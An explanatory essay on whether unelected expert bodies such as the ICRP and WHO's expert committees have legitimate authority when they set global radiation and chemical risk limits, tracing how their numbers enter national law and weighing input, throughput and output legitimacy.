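# The Legitimacy of Unelected Expert Bodies That Set Global Risk Numbers

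## The expert bodies, their numbers and the meaning of legitimacy

Expert bodies that set global risk numbers are committees of scientists and officials who recommend how much of a hazard people should have to live with. A risk number is a limit, guideline value or reference level, such as an amount of radiation per year or micrograms of a chemical per litre of water. Many of the numbers in use around the world come from two organisations. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) deals with ionising radiation, the kind that X-ray machines, reactors and radioactive materials give off. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for health, convenes groups of experts on drinking water, food and cancer. These experts cannot make law, but governments write their numbers into national rules, and nobody who lives under those rules voted for the experts.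 The question of their legitimacy is whether they have a good claim to be followed.

### The International Commission on Radiological Protection

The ICRP began in 1928 as a small committee on protection from X-rays and radium, set up by an international congress of radiologists. Today it is a private charity. According to ICRP's *Governance*, it is registered in England and Wales (number 1166304), runs its secretariat from Ottawa, and draws on about 350 experts from around 40 countries. The experts are volunteers. The annual report, ICRP (2026), gives a larger total of 430 people active during 2025 because it also counts 75 mentees.

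The ICRP's Main Commission, made up of a chair and up to twelve other members, sets policy and approves every report before publication. Four committees advise it on the effects of radiation, doses, medicine, and the application of the ICRP's advice. Task groups do most of the drafting, and 31 were active at the end of 2025. Each draft goes to the relevant committee and then to the Main Commission, and the ICRP posts it online for public comment during this process. Commission and committee members serve four-year terms, while a task group lasts as long as its project.

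ICRP's *Constitution of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (2016) establishes a "charitable incorporated organisation", a type of body in English law, with no more than 13 trustees. The trustees make up the Main Commission and are the charity's only members, so the people who approve a radiation limit also appoint new trustees, and only they can vote to amend the constitution or wind up the charity. ICRP (2025) used the term "self-perpetuating board" when it announced the Main Commission for 2025–2029. No government, United Nations organ or electorate takes part in the choice. The Charity Commission, a public regulator, oversees ICRP only as a charity. For instance, it must consent to certain payments to trustees, but its remit does not cover radiation science.

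The ICRP's constitution leaves it to national bodies to write the regulations "best suited to the needs of their individual countries". In an editorial in ICRP's *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (2007), the chairman called the Commission an advisory body and observed that virtually all international standards and national regulations on radiological protection rest on its recommendations. Kanetake, an international lawyer outside the ICRP, confirms the broad picture in *The dual vulnerability of transnational, science-based standards in the national legal order* (2017), which traces the recommendations into the law of the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Political theorists would say that the ICRP has de facto authority, meaning that others follow it in practice although it has no legal power to command them.

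### The groups that work for the World Health Organization

WHO's member governments choose its Director-General, and the organisation then selects the experts who write the numbers. Those experts therefore have authority delegated by national governments, however indirect and weak the link may be, whereas the ICRP's experts have no such authority.

The WHO group with the widest reach is probably the experts behind its *Guidelines for Drinking-water Quality*, a reference work with entries on chemicals such as cyanide, lead and manganese. WHO invites them from government agencies, universities and elsewhere. Those listed in the acknowledgements include a specialist on disinfectants from the US Environmental Protection Agency and one on emerging chemicals from the National University of Singapore. WHO updates the work through addenda, and PHCPPros' *WHO unveils third addendum to guidelines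 for drinking water quality* reports the third. Like the ICRP's advice, the guidelines leave room for national choice, and countries may adjust a guideline value to suit their social, economic and geological circumstances.

WHO runs two further committees on food jointly with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA) reviews additives, contaminants and residues of veterinary drugs. The Joint FAO/WHO Meeting on Pesticide Residues (JMPR) reviews pesticides. In both, FAO picks the experts who study what is in the food, and WHO picks the toxicologists. The committees usually set an acceptable daily intake, the amount of a substance that a person could take in every day for life without appreciable risk.

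The drinking-water experts build on these intakes. For aldicarb, one of the most acutely toxic pesticides in use, they started from the intake the JMPR had accepted in 1992. They allotted a tenth of it to water, leaving the rest for food, and assumed an adult of 60 kilograms who drinks two litres a day.

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), WHO's cancer agency in Lyon, does not set limits. It has its own governing council of member states, and its staff select a new working group of scientists for each round of reviews. The group classifies a substance or activity by how strong the evidence is that it can cause cancer in humans. The classification does not measure how many cancers it causes at the doses people actually encounter, a distinction that readers of headlines often miss. In July 2023 IARC classed the sweetener aspartame as possibly carcinogenic to humans. JECFA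 reviewed aspartame at the same time and kept its acceptable intake at 40 milligrams a day for each kilogram of body weight. The two findings are compatible because IARC was assessing whether aspartame can cause cancer, while JECFA was assessing how much people can safely consume.

### Two numbers

The ICRP recommends a limit of 1 millisievert (mSv) a year for members of the public. The millisievert is a unit of radiation dose weighted for biological effect, based on the type of radiation and the organs it reaches, so that one figure can represent very different exposures. The limit applies to doses on top of those from natural sources, such as radon gas and cosmic rays, which give the average person between 2 and 3 mSv a year. According to *Dose limits*, an entry in ICRPaedia, the ICRP's online guide, the limit also excludes doses that patients receive from their own medical care, because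 a cap might stop a doctor from giving a useful scan or treatment. It applies only in planned situations, such as the normal running of a power station. After an accident, authorities use more flexible figures called reference levels.

WHO's best-known number for drinking water is one extra cancer in 100,000 people over a lifetime. For many of the chemicals that may cause cancer at any dose, WHO's experts estimate the concentration at which a lifetime of drinking the water would add about that much risk, and they publish it as the guideline value.

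The ICRP's figure is an amount of exposure and WHO's is a chance of harm, so comparing their strictness requires an estimate of how much a millisievert raises the risk of cancer.

### The estimate of harm and the decision to accept it

A risk estimate is a finding about how much harm a given exposure causes. For radiation, much of the evidence comes from Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A research institute funded by the American and Japanese governments has followed the health of about 120,000 people since 1950. According to Kanetake, some 94,000 of them survived the bombs and 27,000 were not exposed.

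The institute's findings go to the United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR), a committee of states. The UN General Assembly's resolution *Effects of atomic radiation* (2019) traces the committee to an earlier resolution of 3 December 1955. UNSCEAR's mandate, which GreenFacts quotes from the committee's website, is "to assess and report levels and effects of exposure to ionizing radiation". It does not recommend dose limits; the ICRP, which is a charity rather than a body of governments, draws on UNSCEAR's reviews to recommend them.

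Researchers can measure the effects of medium and high doses directly in the atomic bomb survivors. At a few millisieverts, the extra cancers, if there are any, are too few to pick out among the many that occur anyway, so the experts must extrapolate. The ICRP uses the linear no-threshold model (LNT), which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is free of risk. If 100 mSv gave one extra cancer in every 200 people, for example, then under LNT 1 mSv would give one in every 20,000. Wojcik and Zölzer, who both sit on ICRP bodies, acknowledge in *The scientific nature of the linear no-threshold (LNT) model* (2024) that the model assumes this proportionality even at doses where no one can demonstrate the effect directly. Rühm, Applegate and colleagues defend the model in *Essentials of the system of radiological protection* (2025) as a prudent basis for policy under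 uncertainty.

In its early decades, the ICRP looked for thresholds, doses below which a worker would suffer no injury. Where a threshold lies is a question of fact. Once the ICRP accepted that cancer risk might continue down to the lowest doses, as LNT assumes, no limit above zero could guarantee safety. It then had to decide, as Kanetake puts it, how much risk is acceptable. This is a tolerability judgement, a decision that a risk is acceptable in view of its benefits, its costs and who bears it.

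The ICRP's own limits illustrate the difference. It allows radiation workers an average of 20 mSv a year over five years, and at most 50 mSv in any single year, against 1 mSv a year for the public. Some of the gap might exist because the public includes children and sick people, who may be more vulnerable, but biology alone cannot explain a factor of twenty. Most of it has to come from views about consent, pay, supervision and the number of people at risk. On its governance page, the ICRP openly describes its system of protection as a product of both scientific understanding and value judgements that take into account ethics, experience and the expectations of society.

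Exposures below the limit require a second judgement. Under the ALARA rule, those in charge must keep exposures as low as reasonably achievable, taking social and economic factors into account. A plant that exposes its neighbours to 0.3 mSv a year is within the limit but may still have to reduce that dose if it can do so at a reasonable cost. *Revisiting Tolerability and Reasonableness in the System of Radiological Protection* (Homma, Le Guen and colleagues, 2026) ties the dose limits to what is tolerable and ALARA to what is reasonable. Rühm and colleagues stress that the aim is an appropriate level of protection, which need not be the lowest possible dose. Operators can measure what a further reduction would cost and how much dose it would save, but whether the saving is worth the money is again a matter of values.

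The water guidelines also combine scientific estimates with judgement. They define safe drinking-water as water that poses no "significant risk to health over a lifetime of consumption". Toxicologists can estimate the risk, but there is no toxicological reason to call it significant at one in 100,000 rather than one in 10,000 or one in a million.

### What legitimacy means

Legitimacy has two senses, and people often confuse them when arguing about expert bodies. A body has normative legitimacy if it has a good claim to be followed, and perceived legitimacy if the people affected believe it has one. It can have either without the other, since the public may trust a careless committee or distrust one that has done its work well. After the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident of 2011, the Japanese government cited internationally recommended dose levels when it raised the legal limit on radiation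 exposure for the public, including children. Kanetake recounts that citizens went to court over the change. The lawsuits are good evidence that the plaintiffs did not accept the numbers, but neither lawsuits nor opinion polls can show whether they should have.

Political scientists also classify claims to legitimacy by their basis. Fritz Scharpf distinguished input from output legitimacy, and Vivien Schmidt later added throughput legitimacy. Both were writing mainly about the European Union, which also has difficulties with distant decision-makers.

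Input legitimacy depends on who takes part in making decisions. A town council has it because the residents who must obey its by-laws elected it. The ICRP has little, since its thirteen trustees choose their successors, and WHO's experts have only somewhat more, through the governments that direct WHO. Kanetake's main complaint about international radiation standards is that the people they visibly affect often had no part in making them.

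Throughput legitimacy depends on how fair and open the procedure is. A losing party can accept a court's ruling because the judge heard both sides, had no stake in the outcome and published reasons. The ICRP can point to the two rounds of public consultation it held before adopting its 2007 recommendations. A consultation shows that people could comment, but not whether their comments changed any numbers.

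Output legitimacy rests on how good the results are. Drivers cross a bridge without having voted on its weight limit because bridges built by competent engineers very rarely fall down. Rühm and colleagues make this kind of claim when they write that the ICRP's system has proven effective in protecting workers, patients and the public. However, they have a stake in the claim, as outgoing and incoming members of the Main Commission and two officers of its secretariat, and claims about results need to be checked by someone else.

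People hold several conflicting views of the ICRP and the WHO groups. Some would leave the numbers to the experts, because few voters or ministers can judge the evidence and the experts' record is good. Others answer that deciding how much risk to tolerate is a political decision, and that scientific training gives no one a special right to make it. Still others suspect that the experts are captured, meaning that the industries and agencies that pay or employ them have steered their judgements. Some critics find the numbers too strict, because they think that LNT exaggerates the harm of small doses and that countries pay heavily to meet limits they feel bound to adopt. Some dissenting scientists think a rival set of experts would do better. The best known of them, in the European Committee on Radiation Risk, would set far lower limits.

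## How expert advice became national law

Disputes over the ICRP matter because governments follow its advice. In 1928 few governments had much reason to, since the advice concerned only the doctors and technicians who handled X-rays and radium. That changed over about thirty years, and nuclear weapons testing was a major reason.

### From radiologists to the general public

The first members knew the danger firsthand, because overexposure had killed many of their colleagues. At their 1931 congress they accepted British protection standards. The committee stopped work during the Second World War, and the radiologists revived it in London in 1950 under its present name.

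The ICRP's first post-war limit for workers was 0.3 röntgen a week (the röntgen is an early unit of radiation), which American, British and Canadian experts had agreed among themselves in 1949. That is roughly 150 mSv a year in modern terms, more than seven times the average the ICRP now allows workers. Rolf Sievert, the Swedish physicist who had been the committee's first chairman, wanted 0.1, as did a German colleague. Both sides had much the same evidence, but the larger, three-country group got its way.

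In 1954 fallout from an American weapons test near Bikini Atoll hit a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and caused an outcry in Japan. Kanetake argues that the ICRP looked beyond the workplace at about this time because of political pressure from a public newly worried about radiation and new evidence that low doses might carry some risk. Its full recommendations were not ready, so in 1957 the ICRP published a short amendment in radiology journals that extended its advice to whole populations. It did not need any government's approval to do this.

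The ICRP also needed money and had to decide whether to join a larger institution. At a meeting in Stockholm in 1952, a small group of members discussed attaching it to a government or a UN agency, but decided against it because they feared losing their independence. Sievert warned them that if the ICRP ignored industrial hazards, a second international committee might take over that work. He spent the rest of the decade looking for funds, and in 1958 he drew up a plan that called for ten million dollars. In 1960, the Ford Foundation, an American charity, awarded the ICRP a grant of about 70,000 dollars a year for five years. The grant was small, but it allowed the ICRP to stay independent while several UN bodies were competing for the same field.

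### The path of a radiation limit

A radiation limit usually reaches national law in five steps. UNSCEAR reviews the evidence, and the ICRP recommends a limit. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for civil nuclear energy, writes the recommendation into its Basic Safety Standards. In Europe, a directive from the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) then requires member states to adopt the limit, and each state writes it into its own law. The limit for radiation workers took this path after the ICRP cut it in 1990 from 50 mSv a year to an average of 20.

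The cut began with a change in the risk estimate, which Roger Clarke, a former ICRP chairman, describes in the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Evolution of ICRP Recommendations 1977, 1990 and 2007* (2011). In 1977 the ICRP had put the risk of a fatal cancer at 1% per sievert (1,000 mSv). By the late 1980s, the bomb survivors had developed more solid tumours than that estimate implied. The old estimate was based on a model in which radiation adds a number of cancers unrelated to the natural rate. The new data fitted a model in which radiation raises the natural rate by a percentage. Since natural cancer rates climb steeply with age, the second model predicts many more deaths as exposed people grow old. The ICRP raised its estimate to 5% per sievert for the general population and 4% for workers.

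A worker who received the full 50 mSv every year for 40 years would accumulate 2 sieverts. Under the 1977 risk estimate, that dose adds a 2% chance of dying of cancer, and under the 1990 estimate it adds 8%. At 20 mSv a year, the total dose is 0.8 sieverts and the extra risk is about 3%. The fourfold rise in the estimate came from the data, but the ICRP's choice of a limit that allows a 3% risk was not determined by the data.

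The IAEA had committed itself to the ICRP's advice long before. In March 1960 its Board of Governors, made up of member states, approved a set of safety measures, published as IAEA's *The Agency's Health and Safety Measures* (1960). A footnote commits the IAEA to following the ICRP's recommendations "to the extent possible" in its basic standards. The standards applied to projects that the IAEA assisted, such as by supplying materials or equipment. A government receiving such help had to follow them or show that its own rules were consistent with them and equally effective. It also had to report overexposures every year, and larger sites could expect up to two inspections a year. For other projects, states could choose whether to adopt the standards. But a country starting a nuclear programme with the IAEA's help had, in practice, to accept something close to the ICRP's numbers.

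The IAEA's Board approved the first edition of the standards in June 1962. According to *Basic Safety Standards for Radiation Protection*, it also authorised the Director General to invite governments to base national regulations on them. Three years later, it let him make changes of detail to keep the standards up to date, with particular regard to the ICRP's work.

After the ICRP issued its 1990 recommendations, the IAEA and five other international organisations began rewriting the standards. According to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Matters Relating to Nuclear Safety* (1993), their first rule was that the new text "should not be inconsistent" with the ICRP's. Their second was to write it, as far as possible, in regulatory language that governments could apply more or less directly. An ICRP group helped them interpret the recommendations and checked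 the drafts for consistency.

Governments had a real chance to comment. The organisers sent a preliminary draft to 173 states and 54 organisations and received about 180 communications in reply. A meeting in December 1992 drew 95 participants from 38 countries. The main disputes that remained were about narrower points than the limit itself, such as how to apply it in underground mining and certain other occupations. A working group of the International Labour Organization proposed letting employers average doses over ten years instead of five in exceptional circumstances, and keep to the old 50 mSv limit for up to five years in very exceptional ones. These were exceptions to the 20 mSv figure, which the drafting rules had by then made hard to reopen.

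The IAEA's standards do not bind states in general, but Euratom's bind its member states. The Euratom Treaty requires the community to set basic standards so that each member state can pass the laws needed to comply with them. Euratom (1959), the first directive, records that a group of scientific experts from the member states gave an opinion, the Commission made a proposal, and the Council of ministers adopted it after consulting the European Parliament. Politicians answerable to voters have the most formal power at this step, but they use it only after the ICRP and two sets of official experts have worked on the text.

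The last full revision followed the same pattern. The ICRP's 2007 recommendations sped up work on a new directive, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to SEC(2011)1098* (2011) reports that the Euratom experts advised the Commission to adopt both their philosophy and their technical content. The Commission held an eleven-week public consultation in 2009, but it covered only natural sources of radiation, such as radon, so members of the public would have had little opportunity to question the ICRP's dose limits. The Commission was in constant contact with FORATOM, the nuclear industry's European association.

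The last step is national rules, such as Britain's Ionising Radiations Regulations of 1999. These implemented a 1996 Euratom directive, which followed the ICRP's 1990 recommendations.

Expert findings can also acquire legal force without any of these steps. Japan gives a monthly allowance to atomic bomb survivors whose illness officials certify as an effect of the bombs. Kanetake describes how the health ministry decided these cases under internal regulations of 1994. Officials estimated each survivor's dose from the distance to the explosion and compared it with a threshold for the illness. In Hiroshima they assumed 50 rad (an older unit of dose) at 1.5 kilometres, 7 at two kilometres and 1 at 2.5 kilometres, and subtracted 70% for anyone shielded by a building. The method relied on a system of dose estimates approved by American and Japanese committees and on the research institute's studies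 of survivors, the same material that lay behind the ICRP's limits. Scientists had produced the figures to study a population, but officials used them to decide individual claims. Applicants learned of the internal regulations only when survivors sued, and the lawsuits eventually led the government to rely less on them.

The steps are also not fully separate. Sievert chaired UNSCEAR from 1958 to 1960 while he was chairman of the ICRP. Euratom issued its first directive a year before the IAEA decided to follow the ICRP, so Europe did not have to wait for the IAEA's standards. Agreement among five bodies is therefore weaker evidence than five independent judgements would be.

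### Water and food

WHO's drinking-water values become national law more directly, when a government chooses to write this advice into its own standards. WHO's provisional value for arsenic, for example, is 10 micrograms per litre. The European Union and the United States have made that figure a legal limit. Bangladesh, where many wells draw on groundwater with high natural levels of arsenic, has kept a limit of 50, and no one can challenge the difference before an international tribunal.

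Food standards took a different path because countries trade food. JECFA and the JMPR, the two FAO/WHO committees, advise the Codex Alimentarius Commission, an assembly of governments that FAO and WHO created in the 1960s to agree on food standards. Unlike the ICRP, Codex gives each member state a vote. Its standards were voluntary for its first three decades. Then, in 1995, the World Trade Organization (WTO) began, along with its Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement), which limits the use of health rules as trade barriers.

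The SPS Agreement directs members to base their food safety rules on international standards from Codex where these exist. Rules that conform to a Codex standard are presumed lawful. A country may set a stricter rule if it can justify it with a risk assessment. The pressure is mostly against strict rules, because exporters complain about rules that keep their goods out and seldom about rules that are too lax.

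The dispute over beef hormones tested the arrangement at once. American and Canadian farmers gave cattle hormones to make them grow faster, and the European Community had banned the practice and imports of meat from treated cattle. JECFA had concluded that the hormones were safe when used according to good veterinary practice. In July 1995 Codex voted narrowly, over European opposition, to adopt standards that reflected this advice. The United States and Canada then challenged the ban at the WTO.

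In January 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body rejected the lower panel's view that basing a rule on a Codex standard means conforming to it, since that would have turned voluntary standards into binding ones. It also accepted that a government may choose a higher level of protection and may rely on a respectable minority of scientists. The Community still lost, because it had not produced a risk assessment that supported the ban. It kept the ban, and in 1999 the WTO allowed the United States and Canada to retaliate with extra tariffs on European goods. In 2009 the two sides reached a settlement that gave hormone-free beef better access to Europe.

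Europe kept its rule, so the committee's finding did not override a determined government. But Europe paid for keeping it, and a smaller economy might not have been able to. The ruling also changed what the two sides had to argue about, because European consumers' dislike of hormones in meat could not justify the ban, however much it mattered in a domestic election. *Building an International Administrative Law of Expertise*, a dissertation from the University of California, Berkeley, describes this as a general feature of agreements on health and the environment. They limit states to arguments that count as scientific, and the parties then fight over what is scientific.

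### Whether states still choose

No treaty attaches penalties of this kind to the ICRP's recommendations. In principle any state outside Euratom can ignore them, and the United States did so with the 1990 set. According to the foreword to the Nuclear Energy Agency report, American regulators had just finished a long revision of their own rules and did not want to reopen them. For decades afterward, US law allowed workers 50 mSv in a single year without the ICRP's five-year average, which left the US limit well above the international one. The government is now reviewing its radiation limits.

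Although the United States declined one edition of the ICRP's advice, it kept rules that drew heavily on earlier ones. In 1995 a US federal appeals court still called the ICRP's recommendations a "primary basis" of federal regulation of the nuclear industry, in a passage that Kanetake cites. US regulators did not reject the new limit over disagreement with the science.

In May 2009, when the United States was considering the 2007 ICRP recommendations, its delegates asked the other members of the Nuclear Energy Agency what it had "cost" them to adopt the 1990 set. The agency belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and most large nuclear countries were members. The question led to a survey, *Resources needed to implement ICRP 60 recommendations at the national level* (Valentin and Bines, 2012), with a questionnaire that the American regulator helped to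 write. That the question came up nineteen years later suggests that most governments had adopted the 1990 recommendations without a full account of the expense.

Britain examined the science more closely. The Health Protection Agency, which then advised the government on radiation, held a public consultation in 2008 on the ICRP's latest recommendations. Cooper, Bouffler and colleagues (2009) reviewed the recommendations point by point in *Application of the 2007 Recommendations of the ICRP to the UK*. They agreed with the ICRP on LNT, on its reliance on the bomb survivors and on its new estimate of the risk of inherited disease, and concluded that Britain's system needed no major change.

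Cooper and colleagues had one serious reservation, about the lens of the eye. The ICRP held that cataracts appear only above a threshold dose, which it put at 1.5 gray (a unit of absorbed energy). Studies of Chernobyl clean-up workers and bomb survivors suggested a lower threshold, as did the agency's own review. But Cooper and colleagues accepted the ICRP's annual limits for the eye, 150 mSv for workers and 15 mSv for the public, until the ICRP had reconsidered the question. In 2011 the ICRP agreed that the threshold was lower, cutting it to 0.5 gray, and reduced the workers' limit to an average of 20 mSv a year.

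The review did identify the weak point, so calling it a rubber stamp would be too harsh. But the British agency had close ties to the ICRP. Clarke, who chaired the ICRP during much of the drafting, had also been director of the agency's predecessor.

Governments also influence the advice before they receive it. The ICRP opened discussion of its new recommendations in 1999, originally planned to finish in 2005, and published them in December 2007. The Nuclear Energy Agency (2019) reports that during that time its committee of national regulators produced eight expert reports, held seven international conferences and submitted four detailed reviews of drafts. In a statement written during the work, the Nuclear Energy Agency (2020) said it was in every member's interest for the recommendations to meet national regulators' needs.

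Open refusals are rare partly because the regulators who will apply a recommendation have had years to object to anything they could not accept before it appears. The ICRP is closer to governments than its constitution suggests, but those governments are represented by radiation regulators from the richer nuclear countries. Parliaments take no part in the process, and neither do most of the states that will later copy the result.

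### Why governments follow advice that does not bind them

The most obvious reason countries copy international limits is cost. A country that wanted its own would need to hire specialists in epidemiology, radiation biology and dose measurement, and keep them employed between revisions. Even Britain, with one of the larger radiation agencies, was short of some of them. Cooper and colleagues warned that expertise in calculating the risk of inherited disease was "very scarce" and that the ICRP itself might have trouble revising its estimates. For a small state with a few hospitals and no reactors, copying the international text is sensible.

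Common numbers also make it easier to trade and to move workers and radioactive materials between countries. Kanetake points out that the ICRP gives states much of the uniformity of a treaty without the trouble of negotiating one. The Nuclear Energy Agency has encouraged its members to adopt the recommendations by publishing reports on how far each has done so, which shows which members are behind.

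Expert limits also affect liability. The American appeals court's remark about the ICRP came in a case brought by people who lived near the Three Mile Island power station, where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. The court held that the federal limits on radiation defined the duty of care that the plant's operators owed their neighbours. A number that began as advice to regulators thus helped decide when an injured person could win damages. Employers have good reason to like a limit with this effect, and a regulator who sets a looser one than other countries can expect to defend it in court after an accident.

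The ICRP's numbers also give ministers political cover, which critics consider a fault of the system. A minister who sets a limit alone takes the blame if it proves too high or needlessly expensive, but one who adopts the ICRP's limit can point to an international commission of scientists, as the Japanese government did after Fukushima.

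## The case for leaving the numbers to experts

Political cover is a weak reason to trust a limit, but the ICRP's defenders have better ones. The fullest defence comes from Daniel Serwer, a professor at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies, who began studying the subject for his doctorate in the 1970s and published a book on it, *Strengthening International Regimes*, in 2024. In a short article, *Could the Norms for International Radiation Protection Be a Model for Pharmaceuticals?* (2024), he argues that a self-selected group with no legal power produced limits that almost everyone respects, and that its cooperative method has advantages over the contests between opposing parties that usually settle such matters.

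The method depends on who the members are. The ICRP brought together people who studied the harm radiation does and people who wanted to use it, because it aimed to make the use of radiation safe enough to continue. Sievert, then chairman, defended this mixture in 1958, calling the setting of limits "a non-scientific task which must primarily be based on scientific knowledge and judgement". He wanted the group to be independent of the organisations that were adding to the world's radiation, but in close contact with them. Biologists could explain how a looser limit would affect people, while engineers and doctors knew what a tighter one would do to a power station or an X-ray department.

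Serwer compares this with regulation in which each side argues for its own standard before an agency or a court. Under that system, companies keep their data secret, lawyers and lobbyists prosper, and it becomes hard to see how the decision relates to the science. He prefers something like "adversarial collaboration", the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's practice of designing experiments with people who disagreed with him. Serwer admits that Kahneman's experiments did not settle the disputes, but thinks both sides came to understand them better.

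Serwer also argues that governments and industries are much more likely to agree with scientists on doses and their effects than on limits, so he would have them settle those first. In the 1930s, scientists were still arguing about how to measure X-rays and radium, so early limits could only guard against visible damage to the skin, the blood-forming organs and the lens of the eye.

### What made the experts tighten the limits

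According to Serwer, radiation limits have tightened more than tenfold since before the Second World War. He gives much of the credit to specialists within the profession: physicists after the First World War, geneticists after the Second, and professional radiation protection experts from the 1970s. They had more influence at international meetings than at home, where other doctors and officials outnumbered them and economic interests probably mattered more. Public pressure and the fear that another professional body would take over the work also helped.

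The specialists did not always win, even internationally, and Sievert argued unsuccessfully for a lower limit in 1950. The tightening is also awkward evidence of the experts' good judgement, because it means their earlier limits were too loose, as Serwer acknowledges. If the 1950 limit of about 150 mSv a year had stayed in force, a worker who received the full amount for 40 years would have accumulated 6 sieverts, which adds about a 24% chance of dying of cancer on the ICRP's 1990 risk estimate for workers. But an elected body would not have had that estimate in 1950 either.

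Serwer writes that radiation experts spent decades trying to seal themselves off from politics and denying that outsiders influenced them. Yet he believes they would not have moved as far or as fast without pressure from insurance companies, courts, public hearings, journalists and protesters. This pressure worked best when some of the experts already shared the concern, and often when new data had appeared. When the institutions later opened up to scrutiny, they lost none of their authority. Serwer's history therefore supports leaving the numbers to experts who work under constant criticism, but it doesn't support keeping the public out.

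Serwer goes further in a blog post about the book, *A new book is a joy. Hackers are not*, writing that the lack of legal authority made the limits "more resilient, not less". This is plausible, because a government that dislikes an ICRP number can ignore it without breaking a treaty, and so has less reason to block it or withdraw. American regulators did not adopt the 1990 limit for workers, but by 2009 they were considering the next set of recommendations. Food standards faced more conflict once the WTO gave them legal weight, as the dispute over beef hormones showed.

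This is a single case, though, and Serwer says its circumstances are unlikely to recur. He would still like similar groups for medicines and other technologies, including AI.

### What a country cannot do alone

Most countries could not work out the risk of low radiation doses for themselves, and lack of money is only part of the reason. Suppose that 20% of people die of cancer without the extra exposure, and that the ICRP's estimate of 5% per sievert holds at every dose. If everyone in a group received 100 mSv, 20.5% of them would die of cancer instead of 20%. To detect that difference reliably, researchers would have to follow about 100,000 exposed people and 100,000 unexposed people until they died. The number of people needed rises a hundredfold each time the dose falls tenfold, to about 10 million in each group at 10 mSv and about a billion at 1 mSv, the public limit.

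No country can run such a study, so scientists have to pool their evidence and argue about how to extend it downwards. Few states employ enough specialists to take part in that argument. In a critical history of international radiation protection, Malone describes how respected international bodies often help local experts make progress in their own countries. A hospital physicist who wants better shielding can more easily persuade a ministry with an ICRP recommendation than with her own opinion.

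This argument is stronger for risk estimates than for limits. UNSCEAR, whose members are governments, already reviews the evidence for all countries, and a small country could use its findings to choose its own limit. It would then need people to turn that limit into working rules, such as how much of each radioactive substance a worker may breathe in. The ICRP does that work too, and a country that adopts its working rules will find it convenient to adopt its limit as well.

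Shared limits are also useful because radiation doses add up across borders. If an engineer who maintains reactors in several countries receives 40 mSv in one year in a country where the annual limit is 50, she has used two years' worth of allowance in a country that permits an average of 20 a year. Abel González called for a single worldwide system in a lecture to radiation protection professionals, *Protecting Life against the Detrimental Effects Attributable to Radiation Exposure* (2004). The IAEA lists eight sponsors for the 2014 edition of its Basic Safety Standards, including the European Commission, the International Labour Organization and WHO, so the same text now covers reactors, workplaces, food and hospitals.

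But wanting a common number doesn't justify any particular number. Drivers need to agree on a side of the road and hardly anyone minds which, whereas people do mind whether the limit is 20 mSv or 50. The United States also kept the higher limit for decades while trading nuclear equipment with countries that had adopted the lower one, so differing must be tolerable, at least for a large country.

### A standard that does not require world democracy

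None of this would matter to someone who thinks that only elected bodies may set rules. The best-known reply to that view is *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), by the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane. They look for a test that global bodies could pass without being democratic in the way that states are. They first consider three simpler tests and find each inadequate.

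Buchanan and Keohane consider three standards of legitimacy and find problems with each. The first is the consent of states. Many governments are undemocratic and abuse their citizens, so they have no legitimacy to pass on, and a rule requiring every state to agree would give tyrannies a veto. The second is the consent of democratic states alone. Buchanan and Keohane find this more plausible but still insufficient, because voters have little influence over such distant officials and people in undemocratic countries would have no say. The third is global democracy, in which everyone affected would have an equal say. Buchanan and Keohane think this is impossible for now, because there is no world public that debates common problems and no political structure through which it could act.

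Under their own standard, there is a strong presumption that a global body needs the ongoing consent of democratic states. It should also be minimally morally acceptable, provide benefits that people could not otherwise get, and behave with integrity. It must give outsiders the information they need to judge it on these points and to challenge its aims. The standard is deliberately less demanding than justice, because people disagree about what justice requires and would have no institutions if they supported only perfectly just ones.

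Buchanan and Keohane hold that a legitimate body gives people a reason to comply with its rules even if they have not judged each one. A ministry that copies an ICRP limit without examining it treats the ICRP as legitimate in this sense. The standard fits the ICRP only loosely, because Buchanan and Keohane were writing about bodies such as the WTO and the UN Security Council, which attach penalties or rewards to their rules, and the ICRP attaches none.

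To be minimally morally acceptable, an institution must not persist in serious injustice, above all violations of basic human rights. The ICRP meets this standard because it recommends limits on radiation exposure and does not expose anyone itself, but the standard is low enough that most scientific committees would meet it.

Comparative benefit is a harder test, because the ICRP must do better than any feasible alternative that could replace it without too much expense or disruption. It costs only a few million dollars a year, but its results are harder to judge. Serwer cites the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb, whose managers followed the international limits of the day. He reports only a few acute accidents and no perceptible effect on the health of tens of thousands of other workers. This is good evidence that the limits prevented obvious injury,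 but weak evidence about cancer at low doses, since a modest increase would not show up among so few people.

Radium also killed and injured women who painted luminous watch dials, and radiation harmed uranium miners. Serwer blames employers who did not apply the limits. He may well be right, but those cases also show that a body with no power of enforcement cannot make employers comply.

The obvious alternative is an intergovernmental committee that votes on limits. It would have more democratic backing, but the hormone vote at Codex suggests that trade interests would influence how governments vote. Nobody has tried such a committee for radiation, so it is hard to say that the ICRP does better, but no one has shown that a replacement would be clearly better.

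For Buchanan and Keohane, an institution has integrity if its conduct roughly matches its stated procedures and goals. Their example of failure is the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme in Iraq, in which more than half of the participating companies paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks. No similar scandal surrounds the ICRP's limits. The ICRP says it revises its advice when the evidence changes, and it did so when it cut the limit for the lens of the eye. Its claim to independence is more doubtful, because much of its money comes from organisations that, in Serwer's words, "benefit from its findings".

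The ICRP does worst on accountability. Buchanan and Keohane say accountability requires standards that an institution must meet, information about whether it meets them, and someone able to penalize failure. No outsider can remove a member of the Main Commission. Regulators can decline to adopt its advice and funders can stop paying, but both groups come mainly from the richer nuclear countries. Buchanan and Keohane make the same complaint about the World Bank, which has answered mostly to its largest donors and too little to the people its decisions affect. WHO's expert groups are formally somewhat more accountable, because member governments can hold the Director-General to account.

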